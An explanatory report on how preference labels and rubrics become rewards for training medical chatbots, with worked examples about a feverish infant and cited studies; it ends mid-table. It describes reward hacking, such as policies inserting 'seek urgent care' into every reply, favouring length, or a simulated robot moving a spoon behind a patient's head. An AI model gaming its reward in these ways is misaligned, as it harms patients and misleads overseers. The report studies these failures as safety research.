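# Pairwise preferences and fine-grained criteria as training signals for AI in medicine and other high-stakes domains

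## How human judgements become a reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but does not make it answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Developers therefore train the model further on judgements of its answers. A judgement can be coarse, recording only which of two answers is better (a pairwise preference), or fine, with a separate verdict on each of a dozen requirements. The choice matters in medicine because an answer must meet many requirements at once, and failing some of them can harm a patient even if the answer meets the rest.

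Suppose a parent types "My baby has a fever" into a chatbot and the model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and long. It explains that fever is usually the body's response to an infection, recommends fluids and light clothing, and suggests seeing a doctor if the fever lasts three days. Answer B is four sentences long. It asks how old the baby is, tells the parent to get medical help straight away if the baby is under three months, and names danger signs, such as trouble breathing, that call for emergency care at any age. Many people would find A nicer to read, but B is far better for the parent of a six-week-old, because at that age a fever may be the only early sign of a serious infection.

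### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that most later work follows. The researchers, at OpenAI, first had a team of 40 contractors write examples of good answers and trained the company's GPT-3 model to imitate them. From here on, "base model" means the model at this point, just before reinforcement learning begins, though many authors keep the term for the earlier model that only predicts text.

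The next step is to sample several answers to the same prompt. The answers can differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. Labellers then compare them. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank the answers, and a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise preferences. Each preference records which answer the labeller preferred, but not the reason.

No team of people could judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in their place. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers relate these numbers to the labellers' choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the formula assumes that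 each answer has some unknown reward, and that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's.

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The model predicts that about 73 in 100 labellers would choose A. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would yield the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5 because only the difference matters, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

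Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. With the numbers above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. If several labellers in a row chose B, training would raise B's reward and lower A's. If most labellers prefer the long, warm answer, the reward model will come to score long, warm answers highly, including ones no labeller has seen.

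### Updating the policy and limiting its drift

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself, which is called the policy in this role, meaning a rule for producing answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needed no new human labels.

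The danger is that the policy moves into territory where the reward model's scores are worthless. Most of the comparisons in that study involved answers from models trained only by imitation, so the reward model had learned to score text of that kind. Once the policy writes something quite different, the score is a guess. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the base model, and training maximises

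$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{base model}).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. One can estimate it from a single answer by dividing the probability that the policy now gives that answer by the probability that the base model gave it, then taking the natural logarithm. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write an answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β set at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 units of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model. Lambert writes that when this control fails, the model can repeat text, suddenly switch languages, or produce reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it slows a change that would help a sick baby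 as much as one that would not.

### The other route: a rubric and a judge

Developers can also compute the reward from written criteria, without fitting a reward model to preferences. A criterion is one requirement that an answer meets or fails. A rubric is the list of criteria for a prompt, usually with a weight for each. A language model, called the judge, reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria and decides which criteria the answer meets. This method grew out of training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. A mathematics problem with a known answer is, in effect, a rubric with a single criterion, and longer rubrics extend the method to questions that a program can't check.

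A short rubric for the fever prompt might produce these verdicts:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age or gives advice by age | fails | meets |
| Advises urgent care for a baby under three months | fails | meets |
| Names danger signs that need emergency care | fails | meets |
| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | meets | fails |

The simplest reward is the share of criteria met, which is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. A reward model trained on the preferences of labellers who favour warmth would instead score A higher.

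Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 20,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, the language model GPT-4o used a supplied reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, served as judge, and the policy being trained was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models.

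Developers can change a requirement in a rubric without collecting new comparisons. If the advice on infant fever is revised, they edit one line, whereas a reward model would need new preferences. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe makes this point about safety rules, which developers revise often. The drawback is that the reward depends on the judge, a language model with known biases, including a bias toward long answers.

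### Rewards relative to a group

Whether the reward comes from a reward model or a rubric, an algorithm uses it to update the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains another model, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. Much recent work, including that of Gunjal and colleagues, instead uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which does not need the extra model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.

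Suppose the policy writes four answers about the feverish baby and their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.18, which gives −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last answer more probable and the first less probable, and the two in the middle have no effect.

If all four answers had earned 0.5, every result would be zero and the group would give the policy no training signal, even if all four were dangerous. The same applies to each criterion when the reward is a sum. If none of the four answers asks the baby's age, that failure lowers every reward by the same amount and the subtraction cancels it, so training does not correct the omission, however heavily the rubric weights it.

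Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives groups whose rewards barely differ more weight than one would expect. If the rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the best answer leads by only 0.02, which may just be inconsistency in the judge's scoring. Yet it comes out at +1.7, a stronger training signal than the +1.4 above.

In its usual form, GRPO also applies the same training signal to every word of an answer. Even if a judge assesses ten criteria, the policy receives only one number per answer, with no indication of which sentence earned it. In this design, finer criteria change how that number is calculated but don't give the policy more detailed feedback.

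### The reward and what it stands for

The developer wants the model to give the parent sound advice. This goal of training is the target standard, as distinct from any score for it. Training maximises a proxy reward, which may be a reward model's output or a sum of verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with human values at large.

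For a while, the proxy reward and the quality of the answers usually rise together. Then the proxy reward may keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which this report calls misguidance. It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. A misguided policy may earn a very high proxy reward even on new prompts, because it has become better at earning a reward that is a poor measure of answer quality.

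Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits the gap between the proxy reward and the target standard, whether or not any intention is involved. If a judge passes any answer that contains the words "seek urgent care", training will favour policies that put those words into every answer, including replies about a mild cold, until parents learn to ignore them. Lambert gives cruder cases, such as a policy that repeats rare words because the reward model happens to score them highly. Training can also be misguided without any exploit. If a rubric omits the baby's age, training may improve tone, layout and the advice on fluids but leave the most dangerous fault uncorrected.

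### What makes a domain high-stakes

Every use of RLHF has this gap. It is a more serious problem in medicine, and to a degree in law or finance, first of all because the rare errors matter most. Suppose a model fails to send a seriously ill baby to hospital in 5 out of 1,000 conversations. If those five answers score 0 and all the others score 1, the average reward is still 0.995. A second model that never makes this error but is slightly less well organised throughout could easily score lower.

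Some requirements are also absolute. Lambert reproduces a prompt for writing science rubrics that defines essential criteria as facts or safety checks whose omission "invalidates the response". Yet the same prompt gives an essential criterion a weight between 1 and 5, on the same scale as optional points of style. If the reward adds those weights up, an answer can compensate for a missing safety check by meeting enough lesser criteria, which no clinician would accept in the fever case.

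The parent also cannot check the answer. They ask about the fever because they do not know what it means, and answer A gives them no reason to suspect that anything is missing. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for five museum artefacts, as in another of Lambert's examples, can at least count them. A labeller without medical training is in the same position as the parent, so their preference can reflect only what they can notice.

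### Two differences between coarse and fine

Comparing a model trained on overall preferences with one trained on many criteria changes two things at once, whether the judge knows the criteria and whether the judge scores each one separately. A judge can know the criteria and still give a single overall verdict, just as an examiner might read the marking scheme and then award one grade. That verdict can be a preference or a score. Wolfe describes a system called OpenRubrics in which the judge reads a rubric and then picks the better of two answers.

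The experiments of Gunjal and colleagues include three rewards that differ in whether and how the judge uses a rubric. For the first, the judge saw only the prompt and the answer and gave a rating from 1 to 10. For the second, it also saw the rubric for that prompt but still gave a single rating on the same scale, a criteria-informed overall score. For the third, a weighted-sum reward, the judge ruled on each criterion separately and a fixed formula added up the weighted verdicts. Comparing the first two rewards shows how much seeing the criteria helps, and comparing the last two shows how much separate scoring adds. If someone compared only the first and third and found an improvement, they could not tell which change had produced it, and might collect a dozen separate verdicts per answer when showing the judge the rubric would have worked as well.

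Each step between the three rewards changes more than one thing. The step from the first to the second also adds new information, because GPT-4o wrote the criteria with access to a reference answer. A criterion such as "advises urgent care for a baby under three months" gives the judge medical information as well as something to look for, and either could explain why a policy trained on the second reward is better. The step from the second to the third also changes the weighting, since the researchers set the criteria's weights instead of leaving them to the judge.

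## What a pairwise preference leaves out

A labeller who compares the two answers about the feverish baby may notice the question about age, the danger signs, the tone and the length, and weigh them against each other, but the dataset records only one letter, A or B. Training has to infer the labellers' standard from many such letters. This inference gets harder as the number of requirements an answer must meet grows, and it can go wrong even when every labeller is careful.

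### One bit per pair

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, and unreliable labels carry much less. Suppose each answer is equally likely to be the better one. If labellers pick the better answer 99% of the time, a label supplies 0.92 bits about which one it is, compared with 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.12 bits at 70%. Separate yes-or-no verdicts on twelve criteria for both answers could carry up to 24 bits, but in practice they carry less because the verdicts overlap and the judge makes mistakes.

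The same preference label can result from many different standards for judging answers. If answer B is both safer and shorter than answer A, a labeller who cares about safety and one who dislikes long answers would both choose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a similar medical case, in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. We can't tell from the label how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how they would compare two longer answers.

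A preference also records only which answer is better, so if both answers fail to mention emergency care, one of them is still preferred. Because the labels affect only the difference in reward between the two answers, they cannot distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of dangerous ones. A developer therefore cannot use the reward to find the prompts on which every answer is dangerous. Grading each answer against a criterion, such as whether it mentions emergency care, allows both answers to fail.

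The label also omits how much the choice matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm trained only on such labels can always select the best model. The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts, where each model is better on one of the prompts. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels would be identical, so any algorithm would give both developers the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

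This is a worst case, and it does no harm if one model is better on every prompt, but real training involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

The Bradley-Terry formula measures how consistently labellers prefer one answer to another, not how important the difference is. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct health information to dangerous advice. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, the formula assigns the same difference in reward to both pairs.

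One study asked labellers directly how much each preference mattered. They compared more than 25,000 pairs of answers and said how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, which took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. On pairs kept out of training, a model trained on these amounts produced the preferred answer about as often as one trained by DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when each pair was weighted by the stated amount (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). Training on the amounts apparently gave more weight to the differences people cared about. This improvement came from a more detailed label, without any criteria. However, the labellers never paid anything and the questions were general, so the study is only weak evidence about medicine.

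### Features that travel together

A more capable model tends to write more fluently, explain more and make fewer factual errors, so the longer answer in a pair is often also the more accurate one. If two features always occur together, we cannot tell from preferences which of them the labellers wanted.

Suppose that whenever only one of two answers advises emergency care, that answer is also one paragraph longer, and it wins 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the advice and the extra paragraph together add 1.39 to the reward, the natural logarithm of 80/20. A reward that credits all 1.39 to the advice predicts the 80% win rate exactly, but so does one that credits it all to the extra paragraph or splits it between them in any proportion. A million more pairs of the same kind would measure the total more precisely but would not show how to split it. A reward that credits only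 the extra paragraph would train the policy to write longer answers whether or not they advise emergency care.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem with simulated robots, where they knew the true reward and could generate the preferences from it. They trained each reward model on 52,326 pairs. On new pairs the models predicted the preferred behaviour 93% to 98% of the time, but the policies trained on them did badly:

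| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most of the robot's recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so a spoon that was further back was usually also closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward positions further back. The policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, which earned more reward than feeding the patient.

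The experiment rules out some simple explanations for the result, because the reward models had plenty of data, performed well on new examples and had access to every feature that mattered. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved the policy, which suggests that the reward model had wrongly relied on them. A simulated arm is very different from a chatbot, though, and a language model may have knowledge that helps it distinguish a referral from a long paragraph.

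### The price of a referral

Even when features vary separately, a dangerous error may be too rare to have much influence. Suppose a team collects 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. In 950 pairs, the answers differ by one unit of detail, such as an extra paragraph of explanation, and labellers choose the fuller answer 70% of the time. In the other 50, the answers are equally detailed, but only one answer in each pair advises the emergency care the patient needs. Labellers choose that answer 80% of the time.

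The team fits an additive reward, with one weight for each unit of detail and another for the referral to emergency care. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a win rate into a difference in reward by taking the logarithm of the odds:

$$w_{\text{detail}} = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85, \qquad w_{\text{referral}} = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39.$$

Two extra units of detail add 1.69 to the reward, so the reward model scores a fuller answer with no referral above a shorter one that sends the patient to hospital. It predicts that 58% of labellers would agree. No labeller ever had to choose between more detail and a referral, so this prediction comes entirely from the assumption that the values of the two can be added.

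The referral's weight is also uncertain, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{50 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}$, or about 0.35, compared with 0.07 for detail. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1, so the referral could be worth less than one unit of detail or nearly two and a half. The weight given to referrals would barely affect overall accuracy. A reward model that ignored them would agree with the labellers on about 69% of the 1,000 pairs, compared with 70.5% for one that always favoured them.

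If labellers had chosen the referral 99% of the time, its weight would be 4.60, and outweighing it would take six extra units of detail. The labels would be just as coarse, so the low weight is due as much to unreliable labellers as to the format. But fifty pairs would be too few to establish such a high rate. Labellers would choose the referral in all 50 about 60% of the time, which would make the best-fitting weight infinite. If they chose it in 49, the best-fitting weight would be 3.89. Estimating a weight of 4.60 with a standard error of 0.35 would take about 800 pairs.

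The proportions in this example are plausible. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a medical test set by comparing pairs of answers on one criterion at a time and discarding comparisons that did not distinguish between the two answers. Only 230 of the remaining 5,505 comparisons (4%) concerned safety. Geng and colleagues argue that overall preferences are inefficient for teaching a model about the many clinical mistakes that are individually rare, because the model has to infer a complex reason from a binary signal.

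### What the labeller did not notice

An 80% win rate for the referral could mean that every labeller saw it and considered it a moderate advantage. It could also mean that 60% of labellers noticed it and always chose it, while the other 40% missed it and picked at random, adding the remaining 20 percentage points. The reward model learns a weight of 1.39 in both cases. But in the second case, everyone who noticed the referral treated it as decisive, and pointing it out to the others could have changed the result.

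Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, makes this distinction precise. A comparison can be hard because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that takes effort to see. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a labeller chooses one answer are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the difference in quality that the labeller would find after full consideration and β is the attention the comparison receives (a different β from the one in the drift penalty). The term η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. A wrong dose in a polished answer has a large Δ and a small β, so labellers split nearly evenly. The standard reward model interprets that as near-equality.

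In this model, the number of labels needed to establish which answer is better is proportional to $1/(\beta^2\Delta^2)$. If attention ($\beta$) falls to a tenth of its value, the team needs a hundred times as many labels, and if it falls to zero, no number is enough. Even unlimited labels measure only the product of $\beta$ and $\Delta$. When that product is small, neither more labels nor a larger reward model can show whether the difference ($\Delta$) was trivial or people overlooked it, because the data don't contain that information.

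Differences in labellers' attention from one comparison to another can even reverse a ranking. Suppose there are three answers to the question about the baby's fever. The first, in terse clinical language, gives the right advice for each age. The second is friendly and lists the danger signs but ignores age. The third is equally friendly but leaves out both the danger signs and the advice by age. Labellers easily spot the difference between the two friendly answers, and the second beats the third 90% of the time. The clinical answer is harder to compare with either, so it beats each of them only 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 55% for the clinical answer and 67.5% for the second. The model therefore ranks the second answer first, although labellers preferred the clinical answer to each of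 the others more often than not. Xing constructs a similar case, in which the majority is right in every comparison but the fitted ranking is wrong.

Xing's formula is a simplification borrowed from economic models of limited attention, and the evidence that it describes people who label chatbot answers is indirect. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models, and found larger inconsistencies between comparisons than chance would produce. No single set of scores could reproduce these inconsistencies. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could differences in what voters want.

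### Labellers with different needs

Labellers often want different things or have different situations in mind. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This slightly improves the answers for most students but greatly harms those who need the money.

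The baby's age can have the same effect. Suppose nine in ten people who compare answers A and B are thinking of an older child and find A better by 1 unit of value. The tenth is thinking of a newborn, for whom B is better by 100 units. Averaged over all ten, B is better by 9.1 units. But A wins 90% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward 2.20 higher than B's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by the average probability that each beats the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their position on each ballot. Under this rule, a strong preference counts for little more than a mild one. As the researchers acknowledge, this stops a small group with extreme views from dictating the result, but in medicine the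 extreme values often matter most.

Even when people disagree, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds reasonably well-behaved noise with the same distribution for every answer. The feverish baby example fails this condition because advice that ignores age is harmless for a five-year-old but dangerous for a newborn, while advice that covers every age varies much less in value. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for normally distributed rewards. Preferences alone cannot determine both an answer's average reward and how widely that reward varies, but adding two absolute judgements, each on whether the answer clears a fixed threshold, can.

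The label can also depend on what the labeller was asked to judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some labels record the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts, because the training data did not indicate which standard each label reflected and the single reward averaged the two. The researchers did not train chatbots on these reward models, but the result shows that combining two standards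 can weaken a reward model's protection against harmful answers.

### How optimisation magnifies the errors

A reward model with a few wrong weights might still rank most ordinary answers correctly, but reinforcement learning also favours answers that score highly only because those weights are wrong.

The drift penalty limits this but does not correct the direction. In Zhao's derivation, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reward and β is the size of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the referral example, the fuller but dangerous answer, which omits the referral, has a reward 0.31 higher than the shorter, safe answer, which includes it. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer relative to the safe one by 1.9. With β at 0.1, the same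 small error in the reward multiplies them by about 22.

As long as detail and the referral do not compete, an additive reward never favours leaving out the referral. The highest score goes to an answer with plenty of detail and the referral, so a good optimiser should find it. But the two compete if answers have a length limit, if readers lose patience, or if the base model almost never writes a detailed answer that includes a referral.

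Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when good things compete and the reward mentions only some of them. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values, and make four main assumptions:

- The person's utility (how good the outcome is for them) rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes compete for a limited resource, so a combination is possible only if its total cost stays within a budget. Raising any attribute costs something.
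- The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of them.
- Optimisation is complete, meaning that it eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

The proxy in this setup rewards only attributes that really are valuable. Even so, if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy rewards.

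Their main theorem is that, for any level of utility, however low, complete optimisation of the proxy will bring utility down to that level or below if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds when moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, along with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. Diminishing returns here means that as an attribute grows, each further unit of the budget spent on it adds less utility, and the gain approaches zero.

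The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, optimisation raises each of those to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. The total falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also plotted utility for a system that starts with high diversity and well-being. Utility rose at first and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

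Training a chatbot only partly satisfies these assumptions. The drift penalty and a limited number of training steps keep optimisation far from complete. A referral is either present or absent, so its value cannot fall without limit, though leaving one out can still seriously harm a sick newborn. Some omitted qualities may also improve along with the rewarded ones instead of competing with them. The theorem is therefore most useful as a warning about the direction in which optimisation can lead, because it gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

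Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this problem. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed during optimisation, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. The other is to update the proxy as the situation changes, so that it always covers whatever matters most at the time. The result applies equally to rubrics, which also omit attributes. Preferences have a partial advantage because labellers can respond to qualities that nobody thought to write down, but any quality the labellers don't notice is in effect omitted too.

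### Whether enough preferences would suffice

The strongest objection to this argument is that the referral example used an unreasonably simple reward. A real reward model is a large neural network and can represent practically any ranking, including one that places every answer that sends the sick baby to hospital above every answer that does not, whatever their other merits. Even an additive reward can do this if the amount of detail is limited. With at most ten units of detail at 0.85 each, detail could add no more than 8.5, so a referral weight of 9 would always exceed it.

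Theory partly supports the reply. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed set of answers, the Bradley-Terry model recovers the right scores, apart from an arbitrary constant, if there is enough data and the comparisons connect all the answers to one another. This assumes that labellers choose as the model predicts. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a proof that, under suitable conditions, learning from preferences reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. On this view, the team in the example collected the wrong pairs and should have asked labellers to choose between a long answer without a referral and a short answer with one.

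*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the reply can fail, even with unlimited and error-free preferences, when a policy cannot adapt its approach perfectly to each prompt. Suppose a policy must either always ask a baby's age or never ask. Asking might be slightly annoying in 99 conversations and save a life in the hundredth. Error-free preferences would record 99 losses and one win, without showing that the win matters more. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any base model and any training method, there is some goal for which the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches available to the model.

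Like Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, this result shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. If labellers' errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, labellers would choose less consistently when less was at stake, and developers could infer how much each choice mattered from how consistently labellers made it. But labellers can reject a spelling mistake as consistently as dangerous advice, and Zhao and colleagues point out that developers mostly cannot verify that errors follow the formula. They also find that a small number of absolute judgements corrects much of the problem, and suggest that labellers could flag especially poor answers, as a clinician would by marking dangerous ones.

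In practice, the main limits are the amount of data and the labellers' attention, since a reward model could represent the right standard if the labels conveyed it. Twelve criteria form 66 pairs that can conflict, so 50 comparisons for each pair would total 3,300 for one type of medical question, before counting conflicts among three or more criteria. The labellers would also have to notice the relevant difference each time. To learn a referral weight of 9 from pairs that differ only in the referral, a reward model would need labellers who miss it only about once in 8,000 comparisons.

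Showing labellers or a judge the criteria can help them notice what they would otherwise overlook, even if they still give only one overall preference. If this raised the referral's win rate from 80% to 99%, its weight would rise from 1.39 to 4.60. Scoring each criterion separately addresses the shortage of data, because it gives a verdict on the referral for every answer, not just for the few pairs in which the referral decides the outcome. It also lets the developer set the referral's importance directly.

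Scoring each quality separately does not remove the trade-off in the referral example. If a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 1 point for each of six lesser qualities, an answer with all six and no referral scores 6, while an answer with only the referral scores 5. Geng and colleagues similarly criticise medical benchmarks that only deduct points for unsafe advice, which they say could let optimisation trade safety for usefulness. If no other quality should make up for a missing referral, the developer has to build that into the rule that combines the scores.

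## Checking what a preference-trained reward has learned

The additive reward in the referral example had two weights that anyone could read. A real reward model has millions or billions, and none of them corresponds neatly to "advises emergency care". Tien and colleagues' robot experiments showed that high accuracy on new pairs does not guarantee that a model has learned to reward the right things. A team therefore has to test the reward model directly, by editing answers and checking how the reward changes, and then keep checking the policy's answers during training.

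### Editing one property at a time

A team can measure how much the reward depends on a property such as length by changing only that property in an answer and scoring both versions. For example, adding a paragraph of reassurance to answer B in the fever example makes it longer without changing the medical advice. Suppose this raises the reward by 0.6, while deleting the advice about babies under three months lowers it by 0.4. The added reassurance then more than offsets the penalty for omitting that advice. Averaging these changes in reward over a few hundred answers gives an estimate of how much reassurance offsets the loss of a safety instruction.

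A language model usually does the editing, and it tends to change other things too, such as the phrasing. To account for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had the language model rewrite each answer to add the property, for example jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so that any general effect of rewriting would appear in both.

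One study tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user on 100 questions each, and had three people judge every pair of answers. The four reward models and three commercial language models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. A team that finds a large change in reward therefore has to compare it with what people want, or in medicine with what clinicians consider sound, before treating it as a fault.

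Some of these habits began as slight imbalances in the training data. Labellers chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer in a pair contained it, in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. On the edited pairs, the five properties had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices, but −0.12 with people's. Training on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced the average disagreement between the model and people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

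Length shows how much of a training run's apparent success one property can explain. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets and compared rewards before and after reinforcement learning among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Nearly all the improvement came from writing more. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length:

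| Dataset | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Wins against starting model, learned reward | Wins against starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 53% | 58% | 59% |

Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may favour long answers themselves. That bias can't fully explain the wins, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training pairs by length, the reward model stopped preferring long answers, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. The original reward model had apparently learned little besides length.

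### Pairs that differ only in a safety error

The most important edit for testing a medical reward is one that makes a sound answer dangerous. A clinician might change "under three months" to "under three weeks", delete an instruction to call an ambulance, or move the decimal point in a dose, without changing anything else. Nobody then has to judge which answer is better, because the clinician introduced the error. The safety comparisons in *ProMedical* allow a related test.

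The team should record how often the sound answer scores higher and by how much. If a wrong dose lowers the reward by 0.1 and a friendly opening raises it by 0.5, the reward model will rank every edited pair correctly, but training will favour a friendly answer with the wrong dose over a plain one with the right dose. Each type of error also needs its own set of pairs. Even if the reward model makes no mistakes on 100 pairs, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

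Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, used similar pairs to train models that answer questions about medical images and write reports on them. They also examined how DPO distributes reward within an answer. DPO has no separate reward model, but it implies a reward for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the answer's probability. This logarithm is a sum over the answer's words, so in principle one can measure how much of the reward comes from "left lung" and how much from "the image shows".

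Comparing words within one answer would be misleading, because each word's term also reflects how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. The researchers instead gave three trained models the same chest X-ray reports and recorded which model assigned the highest reward to the medical words. They repeated the test on reports with medical errors, where the best model is the one that gives those words the lowest reward. Chance is 33.3% in every column:

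| Training method | Highest reward on medical words, correct reports | Highest reward on other words, correct reports | Lowest reward on medical words, incorrect reports |
|---|---|---|---|
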